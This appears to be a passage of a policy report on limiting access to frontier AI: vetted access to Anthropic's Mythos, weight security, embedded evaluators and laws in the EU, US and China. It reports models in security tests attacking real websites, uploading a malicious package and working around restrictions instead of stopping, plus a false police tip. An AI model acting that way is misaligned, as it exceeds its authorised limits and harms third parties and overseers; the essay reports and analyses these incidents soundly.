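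The current version, Mythos 5.2, came out on November 9. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is available to everyone, and Mythos is available to organisations that apply through the cybersecurity programme or a similar one for life sciences. Most ordinary users lose little by using Fable instead of Mythos. On a test of scientific research tasks, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports scores of 74.6% for Fable and 75.3% for Mythos, with the gap coming from tasks where the safeguards intervened.

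### What one approved user can obtain

HAWK is a method for digital signatures, which let a computer check that a message or website is authentic. An international team designed it to withstand future quantum computers, according to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers* (2026). It was a candidate for an American standard and had survived two years of expert review. In July 2026 Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that Mythos Preview had developed with one of the company's researchers.

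The researcher had a background in theoretical computer science but was not an expert in this branch of cryptography. Several copies of the model worked together, read the earlier literature and ran experiments. The decisive idea was to use a hidden symmetry in the mathematical structure behind HAWK. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack, but had not established whether anyone could find one in HAWK. One copy dismissed the idea as infeasible, and another made it work. The researcher mostly gave advice on managing the project, such as how to keep track of ideas. The work took about 60 hours and cost about $100,000, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026).

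For the smallest version of HAWK, the attack reduced the expected work of recovering a secret key from 2^64 steps to 2^38. At a billion steps per second, the old attack would take about 585 years and the new one under five minutes. Larger versions are still impractical to attack, but they need keys twice as long to provide the intended security, which removes much of HAWK's appeal.

Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June. It also gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. When it published the attack on July 28, it informed the standard's public mailing list. The designers withdrew HAWK the next day, PostQuantum.com reported in September.

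Disclosure was fairly easy here because nobody was using HAWK yet. A criminal or an intelligence agency that found a similar flaw in a system people relied on would have strong reasons to keep it secret. Anthropic asks how researchers should handle such a discovery but doesn't answer. The experiment didn't test the access rules, because the user was an Anthropic employee.

The cost is already falling. Mythos 5.2 costs $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, 68% less than Mythos Preview, so the same number of tokens would now cost about $32,000. Most vetted security firms and many criminals could afford that.

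A user still needs some way to tell a real discovery from a false one. In a second project, Mythos Preview improved an attack on a weakened version of AES, a very widely used encryption method. *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), a post on a cryptography blog, describes this result and the HAWK attack as very different in quality. The model spent about a week on the AES attack, and two researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was right. The HAWK attack was easier to confirm because a computer could run it and check whether it recovered the key. Attacks on real software can also be tested by running them, which makes them easier for an inexpert attacker to check.

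### OpenAI's version

OpenAI had a less restrictive policy in the spring of 2026. It created GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model that refused less security work, and offered it to vetted participants in its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. This version could, for example, analyse a finished program for flaws without its source code, according to Blockport's *Anthropic, OpenAI Limit Access After Models Find Exploits*. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reports that OpenAI later did the same with GPT-5.5.

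OpenAI vetted customers to decide who got fewer refusals, while Anthropic at first vetted them to decide who could use the model at all. With Fable 5, Anthropic moved to much the same system as OpenAI. This system is commercially attractive because the company can sell its best model to everyone while reserving the most dangerous uses for vetted customers. Restricting the whole model to vetted customers protects better against people who are good at bypassing safeguards, but it also denies the model to teachers, programmers and others who have no interest in hacking.

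### Keeping the weights from being stolen

All these controls fail if somebody steals the weights. In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, identified about 38 ways to steal them and defined five security levels, each based on the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Rough size of the operation |
|---|---|---|
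| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, $1 million |
| 4 | Ordinary operations by the most capable states | A hundred experts, a year, $10 million |
| 5 | The same states' highest-priority operations | A thousand experts, several years, $1 billion |

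RAND judged in 2024 that level 5 was not yet possible, and would take at least five years and help from national security agencies.

Anthropic reports its security using its own standard, ASL-3, which it first applied to Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 as a precaution. ASL-3 is meant to protect the weights from criminal groups and most other attackers, but not from a state that specifically targets Anthropic or from a sophisticated insider. It is closest to RAND's level 3, though that level also covers insiders. Google DeepMind's safety framework refers to RAND's levels directly, but as recommendations for models with particular dangerous abilities. No leading developer seems to have an independent public security rating.

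One of the ASL-3 measures limits how fast data can leave the computers that hold the weights, which makes theft slow because the weights are so large. If they took up two terabytes and only ten gigabytes a day could leave, a thief would need 200 days to copy them, which gives the defenders time to notice. The limit wouldn't stop someone from walking out with a storage device, so it has to be combined with control over who can enter the building and who can touch the machines.

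RAND measured attackers by their people and money before models like Mythos existed. If a model can find flaws in days that used to take a team of experts months to find, a budget of $1 million buys a much stronger attack, and defences that once met level 3 may no longer do so. Developers can use the same models to look for flaws in their own defences, which may offset the attackers' gains if they fix what they find.

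### Secrecy and outside checks

A developer may also want to hide how it achieved its results. Hubinger and colleagues recommended secrecy even about what a strong predictor can do. But if only the developer knows how capable its models are, outsiders have to trust it to judge how dangerous those models are.

Anthropic and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, tried a compromise in 2026. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment but used free tokens from Anthropic for the work. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true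 figure were 1.3 times or 3 times, and it guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers", as quoted in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material, and it listed the important kinds of evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

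Anthropic's reason for the redactions is serious. If the evidence showed which methods speed up AI research, publishing it would help every rival, including those that take fewer precautions. But hiding such methods also benefits Anthropic's business, and readers can't tell how much of the redaction was necessary for safety. METR says that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so another expert might have reached a different estimate, but outside experts can't see that evidence.

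There is good evidence that somebody needs to check Anthropic's risk reports. In May, METR (2026) concluded that the February report did not adequately support its own conclusion about automated research, partly because it relied on a small staff survey that provided little evidence about the overall risk. In its public August report, Anthropic described AI's speed-up of its research as large but less than double. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that in the private version, Anthropic considered it plausible that the true factor was above two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

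The difference between 1.97 and 2 is tiny, but the public wording sounded more confident than the private wording. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, and considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Five days after METR published the review, Anthropic said in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models.

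A sensible rule would be to keep methods secret but publish the level of danger, with enough evidence for outsiders to judge the estimate. The redactions show that this rule is hard to follow when the evidence consists largely of the methods. In such cases, a trusted evaluator who sees everything is probably the best substitute for publication, though the public then has to trust the evaluator as well.

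### When the holder is careless

Vetting customers does not prevent mistakes inside the company. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Mythos 5 and an internal research model had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. A misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026).

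Claude was falsely told in its instructions that it was in a simulation without internet access. Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library where programmers download code, and Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company's website in four separate runs. These models ran without the cybersecurity safeguards that released products have because the tests were meant to measure what they could do without them. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* reports that the same outside partner built all the tests involved and that Anthropic notified everyone affected.

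The false instructions only partly explain the models' behaviour. When Anthropic edited one transcript to make it clearer that the situation was real, Mythos 5 acknowledged a greater chance of real harm but still took offensive actions. However, the models kept to the exercises they had been given, never tried to hide what they had done, and sometimes tried to stop. Anthropic thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told the model to carry out a cyberattack.

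In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had also taken unintended actions outside security tests, on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases Claude had met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the effects minimal. In one case in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The website marked the tip as spam, but the police called the two months Anthropic took to detect and report it "unacceptable", according to press reports.

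Anthropic was careless in these cases because it wanted a test result and didn't check where the test was running. It was also using the versions of its models with the fewest safeguards, which no customer could get. A leading developer may set the strictest rules for its customers and still use its models less carefully than some of those customers do.

Anthropic has since added a system that monitors for a model probing the limits of its test environment or unexpectedly reaching the internet. The system blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*. In October the company also suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. This is simple and probably effective for tests, but employees still need models with internet access for other work.

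### Assessors inside the laboratories

Outsiders learned of most of these incidents because the company chose to publish them. The European Commission plans to investigate both Anthropic and OpenAI because of incidents like these. For now, though, the closest regular check comes from evaluators the companies have invited.

In October 2026 Anthropic announced, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that six METR staff had received access similar to an employee's. It compared them to the examiners regulators station inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. In November OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove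 confidential information and ask for delays.

An assessor inside the company can compare a public statement with the data behind it, as METR did with the August report, and might notice a test environment connected to the internet. Unlike bank examiners, whose legal authority means a bank can't send them away, assessors depend on access that the AI company offers voluntarily. An assessor who expects to need the company's cooperation next year may also criticise it more cautiously. "Narrow" redactions would be an improvement on METR's November assessment, where Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information.

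### Unequal access, power and time

Restricted access also leaves out many people who mean no harm. Anthropic expects that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and others will need the most advanced defensive tools. In June about 200 organisations had Mythos Preview, which is at most one in a thousand of that number. A small hospital is as likely as a large bank to run vulnerable software, but much less likely to have a security team that could pass the review. Free credits for open-source projects and scans by Mythos 5 help some of those left out.

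Admitting more users makes it more likely that at least one case of misuse will occur. If 200 organisations each had 75 approved users, 15,000 people would have access. Suppose each had a one in 10,000 chance per year of misusing it or losing a password to someone who would. The chance of at least one case in a year would be 1 − 0.9999^15,000, or about 78%. Most cases would do limited damage, and a company that can monitor users and close their accounts can contain many of them. But vetting can't make the risk negligible for a programme large enough to reach most defenders.

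Choosing the users also gives the developers power over the security industry. Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, according to Axios. Axios calls the two developers "kingmakers" because security firms with the best models may build products that others can't match. A developer could favour good customers or leave out competitors, and a rejected applicant would have trouble proving it.

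Shevlane anticipated this objection and answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules for access. Shevlane also doubts that giving everyone the weights would spread power evenly. Each person would be free to use the model but would gain no say in how others use it, and those who already have money, data or legal authority might benefit most. For instance, handcuffs are widely available, but this has mainly helped the police, who have the legal authority to arrest people.

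This is a good argument against treating open weights as the automatic remedy, but it doesn't justify leaving the decisions to two companies. In April, Anthropic suggested that an independent body might eventually run large projects of this kind. By the autumn, the main outside influence on Anthropic's decisions was the US government, which helps review the highest level of access and had already shown it could have the models switched off. An organisation in another country may find that even less reassuring than Anthropic deciding alone.

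Restricted access is temporary because rivals and open-weight developers catch up within months. *Anthropic is limiting access to its latest AI model, Mythos* (Nolan, 2026) reported within days of the launch that the real risks might already be out there. Defenders also now take longer to patch flaws than to find them. According to a joint report by three security organisations, cited by CyberScoop, defenders are "likely to be overwhelmed" in the near term because attackers with AI can exploit flaws faster than anyone can patch them. Anthropic's scanning product, then running on a weaker public model, had helped patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. At that rate, fixing the first 10,000 serious flaws that Glasswing's partners found would take about fourteen weeks.

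## Laws and agreements: which less careful actors they reach

A developer can vet its own customers but has no authority over its rivals or people who run a model downloaded from someone else. Governments have that authority, at least within their borders. Their laws and agreements differ in which of four groups they reach: careless developers, customers who query another company's model, people who run downloaded weights, and developers abroad.

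### The EU's rules for general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Since August 2025, developers of new models have had to document how they made them and publish a summary of the training data, among other things. Developers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangerous abilities, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights from theft. By default, this category includes any model trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations.

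The European Commission has been able to enforce these rules only since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, run its own evaluation of a model, restrict the model's sale or order its withdrawal. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

An efficient follower can stay below the 10^25 threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per token for each weight the model uses, and many recent models use only a small part of their weights for each token. Suppose a model with 2 trillion weights uses only 50 billion for each token and is trained on 20 trillion tokens. Its training takes 6 × 50 billion × 20 trillion = 6 × 10^24 operations, which is below the threshold. The Commission can still put such a model in the stricter category because of its abilities or its number of users, but only after noticing the model.

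Open-weight models with a free licence are exempt from some of the paperwork unless they pose systemic risk. The Commission could order a developer to withdraw a dangerous open-weight model, which would stop official downloads but leave existing copies in use.

These rules mostly don't cover the people who run those copies. Under the Commission's guidelines of July 2025, someone who modifies a model takes on a developer's duties only if the modification uses more than about a third as much computation as the original training. The longest attack O'Brien and colleagues tried on their filtered models used about 0.05% as much data as the original training, roughly 600 times too little to trigger those duties. Removing a model's refusals would usually take far too little computation as well.

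Customers also have few duties. The Act forbids a short list of uses, such as manipulating people in ways that cause significant harm. Rules for companies that use AI in sensitive areas such as hiring were due in August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to December 2027, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026). None of these rules would stop a customer from asking a careless question about the distant future.

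The Act applies to developers abroad if they offer a model in the EU, even for free. If a developer clearly excludes the EU, a company that builds the model into a product sold there takes on the developer's duties instead. But a fine does little to deter a foreign developer with no money or staff in Europe, and the Act doesn't apply to systems used only for military or national security purposes.

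#### The disputed exemption for research

The first test of the new powers concerns two of the most prominent developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. In October the Commission asked them about the security tests in which their models had attacked outside organisations. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission may open formal investigations in December or January. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the companies' replies.

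It is unclear whether the Act covers these incidents, because it exempts research. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported that lawyers dispute this.

Both sides can point to the text of the Act. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, while Article 55 requires developers of models with systemic risk to assess risks from development as well as from sale and use. The exclusion does not cover "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory, which hardly fits an accidental escape. The companies' argument would be weaker if the model was already on sale when they tested it.

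If the lawyers are right, the Act largely overlooks careless testing before release.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. Its main duties apply only to those with yearly revenue above $500 million, which must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. A risk is catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. The incident must also involve a model helping to make a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

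SB 53 clearly covers a developer's internal use of its own models, unlike the disputed part of the EU's rules. Large developers must regularly send the state's emergency office a summary of the catastrophic risks from that use. They must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. The law also protects employees who report serious dangers. But it defines critical safety incidents narrowly. Most categories require actual serious harm, and another requires a model to deceive its developer in a way that shows a greater catastrophic risk. Anthropic's test incidents probably don't qualify, since nobody was hurt and the models did not hide what they had done.

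New York's RAISE Act is similar. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature bring it closer to California's law, and the amended version takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers will have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them. The version passed in June 2025 would have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, whereas the final law relies mainly on disclosure. The earlier version also covered models distilled from a frontier model if the distillation cost more than $5 million in computing.

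The maximum penalty per violation is $1 million in California. In New York it is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. A company with $30 billion in yearly revenue takes in $1 million in less than twenty minutes, so the fines matter less than the publicity. A more basic weakness is that developers write their own plans, so a careless company can comply with much of the law by publishing a plan with low standards and following it.

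Neither law gives customers any duties. A person who fine-tunes downloaded weights would be covered only if they used as much computing power as a frontier developer. Both laws could apply to a foreign company that does business in the state, but state officials have little power over a company with no presence there.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, President Trump published "The White House Accord on Super Intelligence", an agreement with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI (now owned by SpaceX). *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) explains that "Super Intelligence" is Trump's preferred term for AI in general. The companies promised four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, outside audits and board supervision.

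The Accord had no deadlines until December 3, when the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed on the first ones. Each company must set up an internal safety team and hire an outside auditor by December 31. Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the companies also set a January date for board reviews.

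Missing a deadline carries no penalty, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*. The White House is considering whether to make the Accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

Outside auditors, like the assessors already working inside Anthropic and OpenAI, could find the type of mistake that led to the summer's incidents. That makes the Accord more useful against carelessness inside the leading companies than one would expect of an agreement without penalties. But these auditors would also depend on the companies, which choose and pay them. The Accord does not bind customers, people running downloaded weights, foreign developers or American developers that have not signed.

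### China's draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, in a revision that also covers solar power and biotechnology. Companies would be barred from exporting technologies in the prohibited category and would need permission to export those in the restricted category. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that the prohibited category includes large models trained on the country's most sensitive data, and agents for defence, core government work and critical infrastructure.

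The draft has several tests for deciding which other models to restrict. 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article in a Chinese magazine, lists three, any one of which is enough:

- The model took at least 10^26 operations to train.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks among the ten most capable models in the world.

The first limit is the same as California's. The other two would catch efficient models that a limit on computing misses. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, for example, has 1.6 trillion weights and ranks in the top ten.

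The draft controls would not apply to technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. DeepSeek-V4-Pro would be exempt because its weights are public, but Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, a closed model with more than 2 trillion weights, would not be. The draft also exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Foreign customers could therefore keep querying Chinese models, and anyone could keep running the ones they had downloaded.

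New open releases from China may become harder. Since October 16, exporters have had to register certain transfers under an interim rule, pending final rules. A social media account affiliated with Chinese state television said on October 22 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered to release models openly and license them abroad, according to *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026). Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, so the interim rule has not stopped open releases. But registration gives the government a chance to intervene before weights become public. In July, Reuters reported that officials had discussed restricting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026).

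The commerce ministry says the draft is meant partly to prevent misuse, including misuse of systems that write and modify malicious software by themselves. The draft is also meant to keep valuable technology in China. Its thresholds are based on how advanced a model is, not on its developer's precautions, so careful and careless developers would face the same restrictions.

### American controls on chips and models

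The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China, which makes it harder for Chinese companies to train models as strong as the leading American ones. The restrictions have changed repeatedly. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing sales of some fairly strong chips, such as Nvidia's H200, case by case instead of normally refusing them. More recently it issued guidance to stop Chinese companies from getting better chips through subsidiaries abroad. TBS News' *Did China Exploit a Major US AI Chip Loophole?* notes that the guidance applies to future purchases, so existing data centres can keep running, and that front companies remain a concern.

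Chip controls can slow a developer abroad, but they don't make it more careful. A developer with too few chips may run fewer safety tests. The controls also do little to stop people from running downloaded weights, because running a model takes much less hardware than training it. Two trillion weights stored at half a byte each take up one terabyte, which fits in the memory of 13 H100 chips, while training a model of that size usually takes thousands.

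Controls on models have been less consistent. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have required a licence to export the weights of the strongest closed models. It exempted published weights, as China's draft does. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before it took effect.

In June 2026, Anthropic suspended Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after a US government order meant to stop foreign nationals from using them. Officials had reportedly found ways around the models' safeguards (Chow, 2026, *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks*). Anthropic cut off everyone, presumably because it could not quickly tell which users were foreign. It said that the order didn't specify the security concern. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent legal process based on technical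 facts (ABC News, 2026, *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*). The Commerce Department lifted the controls less than three weeks later.

This was the only measure described here that cut off customers directly, whether or not they were careful. It also treated a foreigner's question to an American computer as an export, which China's draft explicitly does not.

Ten days before that order, Trump signed another that lets the government examine the most advanced models for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary, so the developers who most need examining can decline.

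### What the United States and China have agreed

The two governments have agreed to keep decisions about nuclear weapons under human control. In September 2026 they also set up a regular dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for reporting incidents. A warning through that channel could help if a model from one country attacked computers in the other, or if someone stole a dangerous model's weights.

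Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). According to Voice of America, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this.

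These agreements cover what states do, so they would reach a less careful actor only if it were part of a government. None of them limits what a company may train, release or sell. Even so, the two countries may need regular talks before they can negotiate anything stricter.

### A treaty to limit training

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher and colleagues, 2025) proposes a much stricter agreement, under which a coalition led by the United States and China would stop AI from becoming more capable until people knew how to continue safely. People could go on using existing models. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit that thinks superintelligent AI would probably cause human extinction if anyone built it with current methods.

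The treaty would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require monitoring of runs between 10^22 and 10^24. It would also limit further training of existing models to 10^23 operations. To enforce these limits, members would track AI chips from the factory onwards and move any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s into monitored facilities.

The limit of 16 chips makes sense given the other limits. An H100 can do about 10^15 operations per second, and training usually achieves perhaps 40% of that, so 16 of them would do about 5.5 × 10^20 operations a day. A hidden group of that size would need 18 days to reach 10^22 operations but about five years to reach 10^24. A violator could combine several such groups, so inspectors would still have to look for chips missing from the records.

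Because the members would not trust each other, inspectors could check what the chips in monitored facilities were doing, and governments could use their intelligence services and protect whistleblowers. States that refused to join would first face export controls and sanctions. If these failed, members could take "protective actions" to disrupt a dangerous project.

A limit on computing becomes weaker as training methods improve. If the computing needed for a given ability halves every year, an ability that takes 8 × 10^24 operations to train today will take 10^24 in three years. The proposal would therefore also ban research that makes training more efficient or makes violations harder to detect. This ban is probably the most difficult part of the proposal, because a better training method can be a page of mathematics, while chips are physical objects from a small number of factories. AI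 systems also now produce new mathematics in large quantities. Enforcing the ban would mean watching researchers and restricting what they may publish, which many people would oppose even if they accepted the limits on chips.

The treaty would be the most effective of these measures against careless developers, at home and abroad, but it would do less about people who already have a strong model. O'Brien and colleagues' longest attack took about 10^19 operations, one ten-thousandth of the limit for further training. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the political will for such an agreement does not exist yet. Hiscott and Hendrycks report that a campaign called Team Human has begun to demand an international agreement to slow AI down.

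### Who remains out of reach

| Measure | Careless developer at home | Customer | Person running downloaded weights | Developer abroad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, but research before release is disputed | Only for certain uses | Only after very extensive retraining | Yes, if it offers the model in the EU |
| SB 53 and RAISE Act | Large developers, mainly through disclosure | No | No | In theory, if it does business in the state |
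| White House Accord | Six companies, voluntarily | No | No | No |
| China's draft controls | Only when it transfers technology abroad | No | No, if the weights are already public | Limits its access to unpublished Chinese technology |
| US chip controls | No | No | Slightly, by limiting hardware | Slows it down |
| US order of June 2026 (lifted) | Yes, for two models | Yes | No | No |
| US-China agreements | No | No | No | Only governments |
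| Proposed treaty | Yes | No | Hardly | Yes, if its country joins, with pressure on others |

Most of the measures focus on developers, which is practical because they are few and easy to find, whereas a government could not inspect millions of users. Developers can also impose precautions on their customers through guardrails and vetting, so a law that reaches developers may indirectly protect against careless customers.

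No such indirect route exists for downloaded weights. The law could require more of developers before they publish weights, as the EU does for models with systemic risk. After publication, governments depend largely on ordinary criminal law. Making biological weapons and hacking are crimes in most countries, with or without AI. These laws may deter some malicious users, but they are usually enforced after the harm, and careless users often don't expect to cause any.

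### Predictors and agents in law

None of these measures favors developers who build a pure predictor instead of an agent. The AI Act defines an AI system as one that infers how to produce outputs "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions", which clearly covers a system that only predicts. The developer of a full-sized Scientist AI would probably have the same duties as the developer of a chatbot trained with the same amount of computing power.

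Some rules take account of how independently a system can act. Under the AI Act, a model's autonomy and access to tools are among the reasons for putting it in the stricter category. California's definition of catastrophic risk includes a model committing serious crimes without meaningful human oversight. China's draft goes furthest, with separate thresholds for models and agents. According to 荣, one way for an agent to qualify as restricted is to break a task into at least 20 steps with at least 80% accuracy and succeed at 90% of the steps. This threshold is lower than it may sound, because if failures were independent, an agent that just met it would complete all 20 steps only about 12% of the time (0.9^20 ≈ 0.12).

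Exempting predictors from the law would be a mistake, because developers could then build the most expensive part of an agent without review. The case is stronger for rewarding developers that release a predictor only with a working guardrail, because the whole system is then safer for careless users.

Whether a predictor is narrow or general makes a larger legal difference. By the same estimate as before, training Evo 2 took 6 × 40 billion × 9.3 trillion operations, or about 2 × 10^24. The Commission's guidelines generally treat a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 operations and it can generate text, speech, images or video. Evo 2 used well over that many operations but generates DNA, so it probably falls outside the rules for general-purpose models. A 2023 order by President Biden set a special reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly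 on biological sequences, but Trump revoked the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2's release.

### The case for adapting instead

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, argues that keeping dangerous abilities out of people's hands is the wrong goal. She argues that the cost of reaching any given level of AI ability falls so quickly that many people will eventually have it, and that preventing this would take more and more intrusive control over computers and research. She recommends using the head start, the time between an ability's first appearance and its wide availability, to make society more resilient. She calls this period the "adaptation buffer".

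*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi and colleagues, 2024) divides such preparation into avoiding harmful uses, defending against them and repairing the damage. For an engineered virus, this could mean that companies refuse to make dangerous DNA, public buildings filter their air and hospitals keep spare capacity.

These measures have an advantage over every row of the table because they work regardless of where an attacker got the answer. A company that checks DNA orders can stop a customer of a closed model, a person with downloaded weights or a foreign government's laboratory, if they need to buy DNA. Many of the measures would be worth having even if AI progress stopped, since natural viruses and ordinary criminals also cause harm.

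The main difficulty is time. Suppose a protective measure takes 18 months to put in place, and others get a dangerous ability five months after the leader. If work on the measure starts when the leader first has the ability, people are exposed for 13 months. Starting six months earlier reduces this to seven months, as does a restriction that lengthens the leader's head start from five months to eleven. A restriction that eventually fails can therefore still be useful, and Toner's argument is stronger against relying on restrictions permanently than against using them to gain time.

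Starting earlier depends on leading developers disclosing what their unreleased models can do. California's reports on internal use and the Accord's audits could help, even though neither reaches the people who will later misuse those abilities.

Adaptation also works better against some dangers than others. Toner's essay is about misuse, whereas the treaty is meant to prevent a superintelligent AI that nobody can control. Better software and cleaner air would be a poor defence against an AI that could get around them faster than people could respond. Someone who thinks such an AI is likely to appear soon will want the treaty even if Toner is right about misuse.

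Less careful actors can also make resilience fail. Suppose 50 companies sell custom DNA, and each recognises a dangerous order 98% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, a buyer who tries all of them has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98^50) of finding one that accepts the order. That chance would be considerably lower if the companies shared reports of suspicious buyers. But one company that doesn't check its orders is enough to supply the buyer, so this kind of adaptation also needs a law that applies in every country where such companies operate.
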